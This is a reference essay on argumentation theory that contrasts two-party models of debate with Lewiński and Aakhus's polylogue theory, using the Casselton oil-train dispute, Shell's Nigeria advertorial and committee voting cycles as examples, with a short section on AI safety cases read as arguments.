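# Polylogue Theory: Argument Among Many Parties, and What It Changes for AI Safety Claims

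## How argument came to be modelled as an exchange between two parties

Argumentation theory is the study of how people give reasons for their claims and criticise the reasons of others. It draws on philosophy, logic, linguistics and communication research, and theorists want both to describe how people argue and to say when they argue well. Most of their models have two parties. One makes a claim, the other doubts or attacks it, and they go back and forth until one gives way. But many arguments have three or more parties, each with its own position. Polylogue theory, mainly the work of Marcin Lewiński and Mark Aakhus, was developed to account for these arguments.

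*The Dyadic Reduction* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2022) traces the two-party, or "dyadic", view of argument from ancient dialectic to present-day theories of conversation and argument. Greek dialectic was a contest of question and answer. Aristotle admitted only questions that a respondent could answer with yes or no, so "Is every pleasure a good?" was allowed but "What is man?" was not (Lewiński, 2013, *Polylogical fallacies*). Because a yes-or-no question has two answers, it sorts the disputants into two sides before anyone has given a reason. In the twentieth century, two groups of scholars turned this two-party view into explicit rules.

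### The critical discussion

The theory of pragma-dialectics took shape in Amsterdam in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation*, by its founders van Eemeren and Grootendorst, treats argument as a way of resolving a difference of opinion, in which the parties test whether a disputed position stands up to criticism. Their ideal model of this test, the critical discussion, has two roles. The protagonist advances and defends a position, while the antagonist doubts it and criticises the defence. Proponent and opponent are plainer words for the same roles.

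*Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, by van Eemeren and Garssen, describes the four stages of the discussion for teachers. Suppose, to adapt one of its examples, that someone at work wants to replace the Styrofoam cups with paper ones. In the confrontation stage, a colleague expresses doubt, which brings the difference of opinion into the open. In the opening stage, the two settle who will defend and who will question, what they both already accept, and what will count as a successful defence. In the argumentation stage, the proponent says that paper is better for the environment, the opponent asks why, and the proponent answers that paper cups are biodegradable. The opponent can question that answer too, and so on through several layers. In the concluding stage, the two establish whether the defence succeeded. Real arguers skip parts of this, especially the opening stage, and an analyst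 then has to work out what they took for granted.

A critical discussion resolves a difference of opinion if and only if the proponent gives up the position or the opponent gives up the doubt. By that standard, a vote, a compromise or a truce does not resolve the difference. A resolution is also not necessarily permanent, since a new discussion may begin the next day.

Van Eemeren and Garssen list ten rules for the parties. Under the freedom rule, neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a position or calling one into question, so a threat breaks this rule. Under the burden-of-proof rule, a party who has advanced a position may not refuse to defend it on request. Saying "War is always wrong, prove me wrong" breaks this rule because the speaker asks the other party to disprove the position instead of defending it. A further rule requires the proponent to drop the position if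 the defence fails, and the opponent to drop the doubt if it succeeds. In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is a breach of one of these rules that hinders the resolution of the disagreement.

What each party must defend depends on the dispute. Visser, Bex and colleagues (2011), in *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format*, start from the elementary case, in which one party holds a position and the other merely doubts it. The doubter has nothing to defend. If the second party holds the opposite position, the dispute is "mixed", and each must defend their own position on request. Visser and colleagues add two provisos. A proponent who retracts a position has not thereby proved its opposite, which someone would have to defend in a separate discussion. A proponent who has defended a position successfully is excused from defending it again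 only against the same opponent, on the same premises and under the same rules.

### Hamblin's lists of commitments

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian logician Charles Hamblin complained that logicians had no real theory of fallacy. Some well-known fallacies are not faulty inferences. A person who begs the question assumes the thing at issue but still reasons validly, and a person who asks a loaded question makes no inference. Hamblin proposed writing rules for the two-party exchanges in which people argue, and counting a fallacy as a breach of those rules.

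Hamblin called a rule-governed conversation a dialectical system. His definition, which *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes, leaves the number of participants open and gives two as the simplest case. Lewiński points out that the systems Hamblin went on to build all have exactly two participants.

Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, explains the best known of them, the Why-Because System with Questions. The speakers are White and Black. White moves first and they take turns. Each has a public list of commitments, which changes with every move:

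- A speaker who asserts a statement adds it to their own list.
- A speaker who says "no commitment" to a statement takes it off.
- A speaker who asks "Why A?" requests an argument for A. In Walton's simplified version the other must then assert A, disown it, or offer some reason B together with the statement that if B, then A.
- A speaker may also demand that the other sort out a contradiction on their list.

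A commitment is a statement that a party has publicly taken on and can be held to. Hamblin counted as commitments whatever a speaker says or agrees to, and whatever clearly follows from either. He did not require the speaker to believe any of it, so the analyst does not have to guess what the speaker thinks. Pragma-dialecticians likewise study the parties' public commitments rather than their private motives.

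Walton tests the system on a seven-move quarrel. Alfred alleges that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and Dana denies it. Dana asks why anyone should believe the allegation, and Alfred replies that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard. Dana asks for support again, and Alfred says that Mary saw him do it. Alfred's list now holds the accusation and two statements supporting it. Dana then objects that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred could answer that an old lie is no reason to distrust Mary now, or ask Dana to show that Mary lied. Instead he demands that Dana prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought it.

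Burden of proof is the obligation to defend a claim, or to support an objection, when challenged. Walton distinguishes a global burden from a local one, and the rake dispute has both. The global burden attaches to the main question from the start and determines who has won at the end. A local burden arises during the argument, whenever one party asserts something and the other asks for support. Dana took on a local burden by calling Mary a liar. Alfred's demand for support was dubious because he made it when he had an objection to answer, and used it to avoid answering. If Dana had only doubted the accusation, without denying it, Alfred would have had no proof to demand, because someone who only doubts a claim has no position to prove.

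The usual rule is that a party whose claim is challenged must defend or withdraw it. Some philosophers allow exceptions; Robert Brandom, for example, exempts statements such as "I have ten fingers".

The lists also raise the question of how to record a statement that the hearer doesn't challenge. In Walton's account, an assertion goes on the speaker's list. A later dialogue system treats everyone as agreeing with a statement until they deny or withdraw it, so an unchallenged statement goes on both lists at once and commits a silent hearer as well as the speaker.

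### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators submit safety cases to a regulator. Some AI developers and researchers have adopted the practice for AI models.

A safety case has a main claim at the top, for instance that a certain model is safe to offer to the public as a chat assistant. The next layer down contains narrower claims, perhaps that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities and that its safeguards withstand known attacks. The bottom layer contains test results and other evidence. Each layer gives reasons for the one above it, much as Alfred gave reasons when Dana asked "why?"

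So people commonly read a safety case as one half of a two-party exchange. The developer is the proponent and has the burden of proof. A single reviewer, such as a regulator or an evaluation team, is the opponent and only has to ask good questions, without offering a rival account of the system. The exchange ends when the reviewer is satisfied or the developer withdraws the claim. This reading applies even though the developer wrote the whole document alone. Visser and colleagues note that pragma-dialecticians analyse even solitary deliberation as a discussion in which one person plays both roles and anticipates the countermoves.

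### Six assumptions

Lewiński and Aakhus, in *Argumentation in Complex Communication*, describe a "received view" of argument, in which two parties trade reasons on both sides of an issue, in one place and at one time, so that one may convince the other. This two-party model has six assumptions, including those added by the rules of Hamblin and the pragma-dialecticians.

1. There are two parties. One proposes and the other opposes, and anyone else present is at most an audience.
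2. Their positions are contradictory: exactly one of them is true, so whoever shows that one is false has shown that the other is true.
3. The argument happens in one setting, under rules and starting points that both parties share.
4. An utterance does one thing to one hearer. It is a question or a promise or a concession, and it is the same thing for everyone who hears it.
5. An unanswered claim counts as conceded.
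6. The argument ends when one side gives way.

No theorist needs to hold all six assumptions at full strength. Assumption 2 applies only to mixed disputes, because the opponent in the elementary critical discussion has no position. Assumption 5 fits dialogue systems with shared lists, but in the critical discussion, according to Visser and colleagues, a defence stays provisional until the opponent expressly accepts it. Assumption 4 also needs qualifying. Lewiński (2021), in *Speech Act Pluralism in Argumentative Polylogues*, credits van Eemeren and Grootendorst with seeing that one sentence can be both an assertion and part of an argument. Their model still has a single hearer for both.

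### Why theorists chose the model

When an argument has only two parties, the rules are short and fallacies are easy to define. A straw man, for example, is an attack on a position that "the other party" never put forward, and with two parties it is clear who that is. Similarly, a party who shifts the burden of proof can only be shifting it to the other. Hamblin could therefore give an exact account of errors that formal logic textbooks had left to a miscellaneous chapter at the back.

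The model also resembles a trial, with an accuser and an accused, a single charge, a yes-or-no verdict and a burden of proof that everyone knows in advance. According to Lewiński, the logician Richard Sylvan remarked in 1985 that Hamblin's rules look like the rules of court procedure. But a court has a judge and often a jury, whereas the dialogues studied in Hamblin's seminar had no chairman, as Mackenzie recalls in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011). Lewiński and Aakhus observe that plaintiff and defendant typically will not yield to each other's better argument, but that the proceedings work anyway because other people safeguard the outcome. A trial is therefore a poor fit for assumption 6, although it is one of the model's most familiar illustrations.

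Two-party models are also easier to work with. According to Mackenzie, the seminar kept to two participants "for simplicity", and Hamblin acknowledged that his formal rules were precise but not necessarily realistic. He wanted a small system whose properties he could work out, and he judged it by whether it helped explain actual arguments. Computer scientists who program artificial agents to argue also have reason to keep the model simple, because a program needs a fixed list of moves and an unambiguous reply to each. Visser and colleagues treat a single position challenged by a single doubter as the elementary case from which a theorist could build more complex disputes. Lewiński and Aakhus reject that step as unjustified reductionism.

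## What makes an argument a polylogue: parties, positions and venues

Lewiński analyzes larger arguments in terms of parties and positions instead of building them out of two-party exchanges. He defines an argumentative polylogue as an exchange of reasons among several parties who defend distinct positions on the same issue. "Several" means at least three, because the older models already cover two parties with two positions.

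His smallest example has three people choosing a flight from Lisbon to Windsor, in Canada, and each proposes one that costs €800. The first suggests an American Airlines flight that takes 16 hours, the second a British Airways flight that takes 14, and the third an Air Canada flight that takes 12. The second speaker would have won against the first alone by arguing that the shorter flight is better when the price is the same. But that argument also favours the third speaker's flight, so the second can hardly object to it. When there are three positions, beating one rival does not settle the question, and the reason that beat that rival may help another.

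### Earlier meanings of the word

"Polylogue" joins the Greek for "many" to *logos*, which can mean speech, reason or argument. The prefix in "dialogue" is *dia*, "through" or "between", which implies no number of speakers. Lewiński and Aakhus suspect that confusing *dia* with *di*, "two", has helped make two speakers seem the natural number. They admit that "polylogue" has a drawback, since in modern Greek a *polylogos* can be a person who talks a lot.

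Before them, a logician, a philosopher and a linguist had each used the word in a different sense. The logician was Richard Sylvan. Hamblin had treated logic as one set of conventions within a dialectical system, and Sylvan's 1985 paper placed dialectical systems within a larger "polylogue system". Lewiński reports that Sylvan dropped the requirement that only one person speak at a time and did not require participants to be persons. They could be computers in a network, and one of his examples is a committee of three men and a dog. Even a hermit reasoning alone counted. Sylvan sketched four kinds of rules for such systems (linguistic, logical, procedural, and rules for commitments), and he thought that participants need not all share one language or one logic. But a definition that covers both the hermit and the computer network excludes almost nothing, so it is little help in deciding whether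 a particular dispute no longer fits the two-party model.

The Austrian philosopher Franz Martin Wimmer wanted the word for arguments between philosophical traditions, such as Chinese, Indian, African and European philosophy. Wimmer (2007), in *Cultural Centrisms and Intercultural Polylogues in Philosophy*, imagines four traditions, A, B, C and D, and draws arrows for the influence of one on another:

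- In a monologue, A influences B, C and D. None of them influences A, and they ignore one another.
- In an extended monologue, B also influences C.
- In the stages that Wimmer calls dialogues, some of the influence runs both ways. In the most developed of them, A, B and C conduct a polylogue that leaves out only D.
- In a complete polylogue, every tradition influences every other and takes an interest in it.

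Four traditions make six pairs, so the last diagram has six two-way arrows. A fifth tradition would bring the number to ten.

Wimmer offers the complete polylogue as an ideal for philosophers to work towards, and doesn't claim that anyone has ever held one. In *Intercultural Polylogues in Philosophy*, a 2006 conference statement, he wrote that a pure polylogue requires each party to be ready to give up its convictions if, and only if, another party has stronger arguments. He inferred that official representatives of religions or states cannot conduct such a polylogue, because they have interests to defend. That condition would rule out nearly every public controversy, since the companies, agencies and campaign groups involved all represent someone's interests. Lewiński uses Wimmer's diagrams but not his theory of cultures.

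The linguist was Catherine Kerbrat-Orecchioni, whose *Introducing polylogue* (2004) opened a special issue of a linguistics journal by defining the term. It followed her earlier work on "trilogues", or three-way conversations. By her definition, which Lewiński quotes, a polylogue is any communicative situation that brings together several participants, meaning "real live individuals". Researchers in this tradition record how participants take turns, talk over one another and split one conversation into two. For example, *Coalitions in polylogues* (Bruxelles and Kerbrat-Orecchioni, 2004) studied who sided with whom in a radio discussion among film critics and in divorce meetings at notaries' offices, and distinguished coalitions that depend on the setting from those that do not. Conversation analysts describe such exchanges but do not judge who argued well.

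### Counting people or counting positions

Lewiński wants to judge how good arguments are, so he counts parties by position. He defines a party as a person or group that consistently argues for one position, and a position as a stated answer to the question in dispute. The question must be open, such as "Who should receive the prize?" A theory of good argument is concerned with whether a position withstands criticism, which doesn't depend on how many people voice it.

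Counting speakers and counting positions often give different answers. When two political parties debate in a parliament, each with a consistent programme, several hundred people may speak, so the debate is a polylogue by Kerbrat-Orecchioni's definition. Aakhus and Lewiński (2016), in *Advancing Polylogical Analysis of Large-Scale Argumentation*, classify it as a dialogue. By their criterion, it would become a polylogue if some members of one party broke away to defend a third policy, even with no new participants.

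Lewiński treats a team in the same way. When three colleagues argue for one view against a single critic, there are four speakers but two parties, as long as the three keep to that view. A group that will issue a single decision can also contain several parties. *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2014) gives the example of an academic committee choosing the researcher of the year. Its five members defend three positions, so their discussion is a polylogue of three parties.

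A speaker who addresses a divided crowd is in the situation of Wimmer's first diagram. Her task is harder than persuading one listener, because she has to find reasons that will work on each faction or appeal to something they all accept. But Wimmer considers this a monologue because all the influence runs from her to the crowd, and Lewiński's definition of a polylogue also requires interaction. The factions become parties once they start to answer her and one another.

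One person weighing several options is the opposite of the parliament case, with several positions but only one live individual, so Kerbrat-Orecchioni's definition excludes this one. Lewiński remarks in passing that such a person is engaged in an "inner polylogue". He can say so because he identifies parties by their positions, and one person can consider several.

Lewiński's definition of parties as the holders of positions works less well for people who only doubt. It implies that a crowd of sceptics who propose nothing adds no party to the argument. Yet in the elementary critical discussion, the opponent holds no position and is still one of the two parties.

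### The parties in the Casselton oil-train dispute

On December 30, 2013, a train of 106 cars carrying crude oil hit a derailed soybean train on the edge of Casselton, North Dakota. Twenty tank cars derailed and 18 ruptured. About 400,000 gallons of oil spilled, much of it burned, and residents left the town. Earlier that year, an oil-train explosion in Quebec had killed 47 people. Drillers were producing oil by fracking, which means forcing liquid into deep rock to release oil and gas. They were doing this in places with few pipelines, so they sent the oil out by rail. American rail shipments of crude grew from 9,500 carloads in 2008 to about 400,000 in 2013.

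Aakhus and Lewiński try out their scheme of players, positions and places (their words for parties, positions and venues) on the dispute that followed. They chose an ordinary news report, by Clifford Krauss and Jad Mouawad in the *New York Times* of January 25, 2014, because a journalist mentions many of the people involved and the places where they talk. Krauss and Mouawad present the story as a contest between oil "producers" and their "critics". Aakhus and Lewiński count many more players: residents of Casselton, the state governor, federal safety investigators, federal regulators, outside experts such as a rail consultant and a former regulator, and separate associations for the railroads, the owners of the freight cars and the oil companies.

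| Party | What it wanted | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Refit the 92,000 tank cars that carry flammable liquids, or phase them out "aggressively" | Aakhus and Lewiński infer a business reason: without safer transport the oil trade will not grow |
| Car owners | Keep the existing cars, with minor changes over ten years | The cars already give substantial protection in a derailment |
| Safety investigators | Better standards, quickly | The cars puncture too easily to carry flammable cargo |
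| Regulators | Safer oil trains, under rules drawn up in consultation with the industry | Crude from this oilfield is a significant fire risk |
| State governor | Better tank cars first | The cars are dangerous; Aakhus and Lewiński suppose that he also wanted the oil business to continue |
| Residents | Slower trains and slower oil production | Fear for the town |

The industry could not take a single position because different companies produced the oil, owned the cars and ran the railroads. In 2011 the railroads and car owners agreed to build stronger new cars, and both resisted changes to the old ones because of the cost. By November 2013 the railroads supported refitting the old cars, while the car owners still wanted only minor modifications, so by Lewiński's definition they had gone from one party to two.

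Aakhus and Lewiński also separate players who are easily lumped together. Safety investigators ask what caused the accident and who was to blame. Regulators consider what rules should govern future trains, and consult the industry as they write them. Both may criticise the oil producers, but in different ways. The governor and the residents both complained about the trains, but the governor's answer was a better tank car, while the residents questioned how much oil the state should be producing.

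The number of parties depends a good deal on how the analyst words the question. If the question is "Should the old tank cars be replaced or rebuilt?", the railroads, the investigators and the governor are broadly on one side and the car owners are on the other. If the question is "What should be done about oil trains?", there are several answers, and some of them are compatible, because a government could order both stronger cars and slower trains. Aakhus and Lewiński grant that an analyst can always extract a basic quarrel between producers and critics, but reply that this description cannot explain why each player chose its particular arguments. Their reply is fair, but it changes the criterion for counting parties, because they distinguish the investigators from the regulators mainly by their jobs and the kinds of argument that go with them, not by their stated positions.

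There is also less evidence than the diagram of players suggests. The residents' position comes from one coffee-shop owner, who told the newspaper what "most people" in town thought. Environmental groups, prominent in the wider quarrel over fracking, do not appear in the report. The case therefore demonstrates the method, but it is weak evidence of how the sides divided in the wider controversy.

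### Disagreement space

This argument started when companies ran trains and people objected, without anyone having published a thesis. Aakhus and Lewiński use the idea of a disagreement space to explain how an action can become a position. They take the idea from the argumentation scholar Sally Jackson and from pragma-dialectics. The disagreement space around an utterance or action is everything in it that somebody could object to: what the person said, what they implied, and what they can plausibly be taken to have committed themselves to.

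Most of these possible objections never come up. When someone raises one, Aakhus and Lewiński say that person has "called out" the other party. For example, a railroad might send crude oil through a town in a type of tank car that dates from 1964 and traditionally carried nonflammable liquids. The company may never have said that this is safe enough, but its conduct implies it. When a resident complains, the company has to defend the claim or change what it does.

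An argument can then expand in three ways. First, people can take up the logical implications of a statement. If the car owners say that their cars give substantial protection, an objector can ask whether that holds for the unusually volatile crude from North Dakota. Second, people can take up what an action implies about the obligations of the person who performs it, as when they ask why the industry kept using cars that safety officials had warned about for more than twenty years. Earlier theories covered both. Aakhus and Lewiński add a third, in which the parties start to disagree about where, and under what rules, they should be arguing.

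### Five venues, and the struggle over them

A venue is a setting with its own rules and access in which people conduct part of an argument. It need not be a building. Aakhus and Lewiński use the word for when and how people come together as well as where, so a newspaper qualifies. They find five venues in the Casselton story:

1. Kerry's Kitchen, the coffee shop where residents met and gossiped.
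2. A closed meeting at which the transportation secretary and federal regulators called railroad executives to account. The executives promised to look at slowing the trains or routing them away from populated areas.
3. A private negotiation between the industry and regulators, after which the oil companies' association promised to share test data that it had called proprietary.
4. The home of the assistant fire chief, who came back from the fire at three in the morning and heard his wife say that they should sell the house and move.
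5. The newspaper report itself, which reached the public but which a private company controlled.

The newspaper may be describing the same meeting with regulators twice, in which case the list is one venue too long. Still, the venue affects who may speak and which reasons count as relevant. Executives in the closed meeting could commit their companies to slower trains, which nobody in the coffee shop could do. Residents could say in the coffee shop that the state should produce less oil, but that remark might have been out of order in a meeting about the safety of convoys.

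People who understand this will try to influence the choice of venue. Aakhus and Lewiński describe three ways to do it. The first, known in political science as venue shopping, is for a party to take its case to whichever existing venue it expects to give it the best hearing. In the oil-train case, they say, industry and government had reason to care whether the matter went to court or to a private meeting. Another of their examples is Shell's choice to defend its conduct in Nigeria in a newspaper advertisement in 1995.

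The second way is to change the rules of an existing venue, which they call venue entrepreneurship. They suggest that the industry may have done this by arranging with government to control how official industry information reached other people. The news report gives only limited support for this, because it mentions the promise to share test data but not who would control access to them.

The third way is to create a new venue, such as an online discussion site that a company runs on its own server. Aakhus and Lewiński are inconsistent about whether anyone did this after Casselton, first calling venue creation "less apparent" in the story and a paragraph later calling it evident. The report contains no clear instance of it, so the oil-train case is much better evidence for choosing venues than for creating them.

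Disputes over the forum are much older than online discussion sites. The ancient Greek rhetorician Hermagoras distinguished four lines of defence for an accused person. The last, which he seems to have considered a last resort, was to object to the procedure, for example by saying that this was the wrong court or the wrong time for a trial. Aakhus and Lewiński agree that such an objection can be petty, as when a murderer with no other defence quibbles over the judge's competence. But they think the choice of forum matters much more now, because the parties to a modern controversy have many forums to choose from and can build new ones.

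### From a type of argument to the normal case

In *Argumentation in Complex Communication*, which went online in February 2023, Lewiński and Aakhus widen the scheme. They open with a property sale that begins in a café, where one neighbour half-jokingly offers to buy land that another owns. Somebody overhears and tells a friend, and an estate agent rings the owner on the friend's behalf. The owner inherited the land jointly with three siblings, who cannot agree on a price and hire their own agent. Then the bank wants an inspection, and the government wants the boundaries certified and any debts on the land cleared. Describing all this as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price would leave out most of what determined the outcome.

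Only some of the people in this story are parties under Lewiński's 2013 definition. The siblings are parties if they defend different prices. The eavesdropper defends no position, and an inspector who certifies the state of the property may never have to argue about whether to sell it. Lewiński and Aakhus include the eavesdropper and the inspector because they are studying a chain of events in which a remark in a café can affect people who were not there.

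In another chapter, *Seeing Polylogue*, Lewiński and Aakhus (2022) call polylogue the natural state of affairs for argumentation and ask how people produce the settings in which they argue. The next chapter, *Embracing Polylogue* (2022), reviews earlier uses of the word and lists eleven "polylogical facts", features of many-party communication that two-party analysis leaves out. In *Descriptive Analysis of Polylogues*, Lewiński and Aakhus (2022) also apply the scheme to a corporate advertorial, a news story and an editorial, all on energy and the environment. They argue that the editorial was itself an attempt to redesign the polylogue that had prompted it.

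The claim that polylogue is the natural state of argument is broader than the 2013 definition, under which some arguments are not polylogues. For example, a debate in a parliament of several hundred members is not a polylogue if the members defend only two positions. The broader claim is easier to accept as advice to look for third parties and other venues before describing an argument as two-party, though an analyst may find none.

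## Can a many-party argument be split into two-party arguments?

An analyst who finds three or more parties in a dispute can still try to apply a two-party model to it. *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* describes two ways of doing this. The analyst can merge the parties into two camps, one for and one against, or split the dispute into several arguments with two parties each. Lewiński and Aakhus argue that neither gives an adequate account of the whole dispute. Their argument, which runs through several papers, has four premises:

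1. Some arguments start from an open question, such as who should receive a prize, and the parties defend contrary answers. At most one answer is right, and all of them may be wrong.
2. Anyone who analyses such an argument with a two-party model has to merge the parties or split the dispute.
3. Merging turns people who oppose the same position into allies, even if they also oppose each other, so some positions drop out of the analysis.
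4. Splitting gives a separate result for each pair. It ignores what a party's argument in one exchange commits it to in another, and the separate results may not add up to a verdict on the original question.

If all four premises are true, a two-party model is inadequate for arguments of this kind. Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 seems to leave out a device that Lewiński finds in the work of Prakken, who designs computer models of argument. Prakken stipulates that anyone who is neither the proponent nor the opponent of a claim is neutral about it. But this is a form of splitting, because the analyst studies one pair at a time and sets everyone else aside. So whether the argument succeeds depends on premises 3 and 4.

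### Merging: the committee and the Shell advertorial

On the committee choosing a researcher of the year, members A, C and D each support a different one of the three candidates. If an analyst starts with C's candidate, C is the proponent, and A and D, who both object, together are the opponent. Aakhus and Lewiński point out that A and D look like allies only while the discussion is about C's candidate. They want different people to win, so they are also competitors.

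The difference matters when one of them gives a reason. If A objects that C's candidate has published too little, but D's candidate has published even less, the objection damages D more than C, and D ought to resist it. An analyst who has put A and D in one camp will count the objection in favour of both. And if C gives way, the merged camp has won, but the committee still has two candidates and no decision.

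Merging critics does no harm when they share a position or only have doubts. Premise 3 therefore applies only to critics who have rival answers.

Pragma-dialecticians merged parties in this way when they analysed an advertorial by the oil company Shell. Campaigners had accused Shell of being too close to Nigeria's military regime, of neglecting the environment and local communities, and of complicity in the death of Ken Saro-Wiwa, a Nigerian dissident and environmental activist. Shell replied in November 1995 with the advertorial, titled "Clear thinking in troubled times", which ran in major newspapers around the world.

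According to Aakhus and Lewiński, van Eemeren and Houtlosser first recognised three parties: Shell, the campaigners and a supposedly neutral public. Van Eemeren later explained that Shell was trying to separate the public from the campaigners so that it could treat the public as a possible ally. But his step-by-step chart of the argument has only two roles, one for Shell and one for the public and the campaigners together as "Opponents". The chart therefore cannot show the division he said Shell was trying to create.

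Van Eemeren's study leaves out Shell's investors, although Tindale, who analysed the same text as rhetoric, noticed that much of it is aimed at them. Shell made clear that it did not expect to leave Nigeria, and its future there depended partly on convincing these investors. Aakhus and Lewiński add several more possible parties, including Saro-Wiwa's family, the Ogoni communities affected by the drilling, the Nigerian government and rival oil companies.

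The split also left out some positions. Van Eemeren observed that Shell first denied blame and then, in response to the charge of supporting the regime, began to discuss policy. Whether Shell was complicit in a death is a yes-or-no question, but the question of what it should do next has at least three answers: leave, stay and change its ways, or carry on as before. Aakhus and Lewiński combine the two questions and arrive at five positions.

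| Party | Was Shell to blame? | What should Shell do? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | No | Carry on much as before |
| Campaigners | Yes | Leave Nigeria |
| Concerned investors | Undecided | Stay, with some change to the business |
| Some Nigerians | Yes | Stay, and make amends through policies that favour citizens over the government |
| Rival companies | They would rather it were not | Leave |

The campaigners and the Nigerians in the fourth row agree that Shell did wrong but disagree about whether it should leave. An analyst who calls both "Opponents" omits that disagreement, as with A and D in the committee.

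However, the table is partly guesswork, because Aakhus and Lewiński quote no investors, Nigerians or competitors and instead infer what each group would probably want. A rival company, for example, probably wouldn't have argued in public that Shell was innocent and should leave anyway. Lewiński defines a party as someone who argues for a position, so some rows of the table may not represent parties to the controversy.

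Van Eemeren could also reply that he was explaining one text and had no need to map the whole controversy. Aakhus and Lewiński answer that the omissions weaken his explanation of the text too, because the purpose of a move depends on whom it is meant for. This is a good answer for the investors. Shell's insistence on staying in Nigeria would hardly win over campaigners who wanted it out, but it makes sense as reassurance to shareholders. The answer is weaker for the rival companies, since nothing in the advertorial appears to depend on them.

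### Splitting: the budget debate and the three flights

Splitting the three positions into three pairs avoids the mistake about A and D, because their disagreement is analysed separately. Analysts have used this method successfully on trials. Feteris, for example, treated court proceedings as two simultaneous critical discussions, one between the prosecution and the judge and the other between the defence and the judge. But a criminal court decides a single yes-or-no question, and its procedure already divides the argument this way.

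In 2003 the logician Bonevac raised the general objection that defending a position against several opponents at once requires more than meeting the demands of each separate dispute. His example was President Clinton, who often had to answer doubts from fellow Democrats and objections from Republicans at the same time. Van Rees, defending pragma-dialectics, replied that the theory already allows for an arguer with several opponents, and that it is useful to treat a many-party discussion as several two-party exchanges.

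Lewiński (2011), in *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue*, tests van Rees's reply on an imaginary budget debate. A minority centre-left government defends its austerity budget as the best balance between cuts and tax rises. The left-wing opposition says that there are too many cuts and too few tax rises, and the centre-right says the reverse. The government could tell the left that the cuts are small and the rise in VAT, a sales tax, is big enough, and tell the right that every public worker will take a 5% pay cut and VAT will rise only slightly.

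An analyst who takes the exchanges one at a time might accept both replies, but together they look like an attempt to hold incompatible positions. Pragma-dialectics, however, doesn't require an arguer to be consistent across two discussions with different opponents and starting points. Lewiński therefore presents van Rees with a dilemma. If the two opponents belong to one critical discussion, she has merged them. If they belong to two, the government doesn't have to give them compatible answers, even though it is speaking in one parliament about one budget.

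In Lewiński's story the government avoids the inconsistency by answering only the right, whose abstention is enough to pass the budget. He finds this paradoxical because the government's reply is reasonable in its argument with the right but fallacious in its argument with the left, whose objection goes unanswered. J. Anthony Blair, in a published commentary on the paper, doubted that there was any paradox. He suggested that the government may simply have chosen to argue with the right, which would make the left an onlooker. Blair is correct that the two verdicts don't contradict each other, since a good answer to one person can be no answer to another. But the left is an unusual onlooker, because it has raised an objection in the debate and will vote on the result.

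A defender of splitting could weaken the dilemma by adding a rule that whatever a party says to one opponent goes on a single public list of commitments, which every other opponent may use. Hamblin's commitment lists would work with little change. The left could then quote what the government promised the right, and the government would have to explain itself. Each exchange would still have two parties, but the rule would govern all the exchanges together, and an analyst who studied only one of them would have no use for it.

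Lewiński's example of the three flights needs the same rule. The British Airways supporter wins on speed against American Airlines, then loses on speed to Air Canada. Lewiński describes this as a change from reciprocity to transitivity, in which the supporter has to answer both to his original opponent and to "someone else". If the exchanges were treated separately, he could rely on speed in the first and deny in the second that speed matters.

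Apart from that, splitting works well on the flights. Air Canada wins both of its comparisons, British Airways wins one and American Airlines wins none, so comparing them in pairs gives a complete ranking. The example doesn't show that an analyst who compares every pair will miss the best answer.

### Three candidates who beat one another

Two-party debates might not produce an overall winner if their results formed a cycle, a possibility Lewiński raised in the budget paper. Suppose the left defeats the government and the government defeats the right, but the right defeats the left when the two opposition parties debate each other. It would then be unclear whose position should prevail. He compares the situation to a chess tournament in which White beats Black, Black beats Yellow and Yellow beats White.

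Lewiński supposes that the debates turn out this way but does not give arguments that would produce this result. The scores below, invented for this reference, show one way it could happen. Three candidates for researcher of the year each have a mark from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on three criteria.

| Candidate | Publications | Teaching | Public outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
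| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that a candidate wins a comparison by being better on more of the criteria.

- X beats Y, with better marks for publications and outreach.
- Y beats Z, with better marks for publications and teaching.
- Z beats X, with better marks for teaching and outreach.

Every candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, each time by two criteria to one, so each supporter can truthfully say that their candidate is better than one of its rivals on most criteria. Each pair of supporters has compared their two candidates correctly, but the three results together don't determine a winner.

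The committee might try to get out of the circle by holding the comparisons in sequence, with the loser dropping out. If X meets Y first, X goes through and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Y goes through and then loses to X. If Z meets X first, Z goes through and then loses to Y. Whichever candidate sits out the first comparison wins the prize, so a chair who controls the agenda can choose the winner while every comparison remains fair. (Groups that vote on one premise at a time run into a related problem.)

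The circle depends on the rule of counting criteria, so splitting is not its only cause. The flights cannot form a circle because they differ only in travel time, and if one flight is shorter than a second and the second is shorter than a third, the first is also shorter than the third. The committee could also avoid the circle by counting publications double, which would give X 9 points, Y 8 and Z 7.

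A many-party model, which looks at all three candidates at once, doesn't produce a winner either, because each candidate is first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, and each has 6 points in all. Its more limited advantage is that an analyst who sees all three comparisons can tell that the committee needs to argue about how much each criterion matters, while an analyst who sees only X against Y will think that X has won.

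### The defence of two-party analysis

Pragma-dialectics covers contrary positions as well as contradictory ones. Contraries can arise in what pragma-dialecticians call a qualitatively multiple dispute, where the second speaker puts forward an alternative to the first speaker's position instead of merely denying it. If one person says that X should have the prize and another says that Y should, the second has implied that the first is wrong. Each then has a position to defend, and both may be mistaken.

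Lewiński argues in a footnote that if two arguers discuss only two of several possible answers, they create a false dilemma, meaning that they treat two options as the only ones. If several parties defend several answers, the dispute is a polylogue. He hopes that this is not itself a false dilemma, but the first half of his answer is too strong. Two committee members can compare X with Y while knowing that Z is also a candidate. They go wrong only if they conclude that X should win because it is better than Y.

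The second half is more persuasive. Pragma-dialectics builds complicated disputes out of elementary ones, but having a name for multiple disputes does not give an analyst a way to combine the results of the elementary ones.

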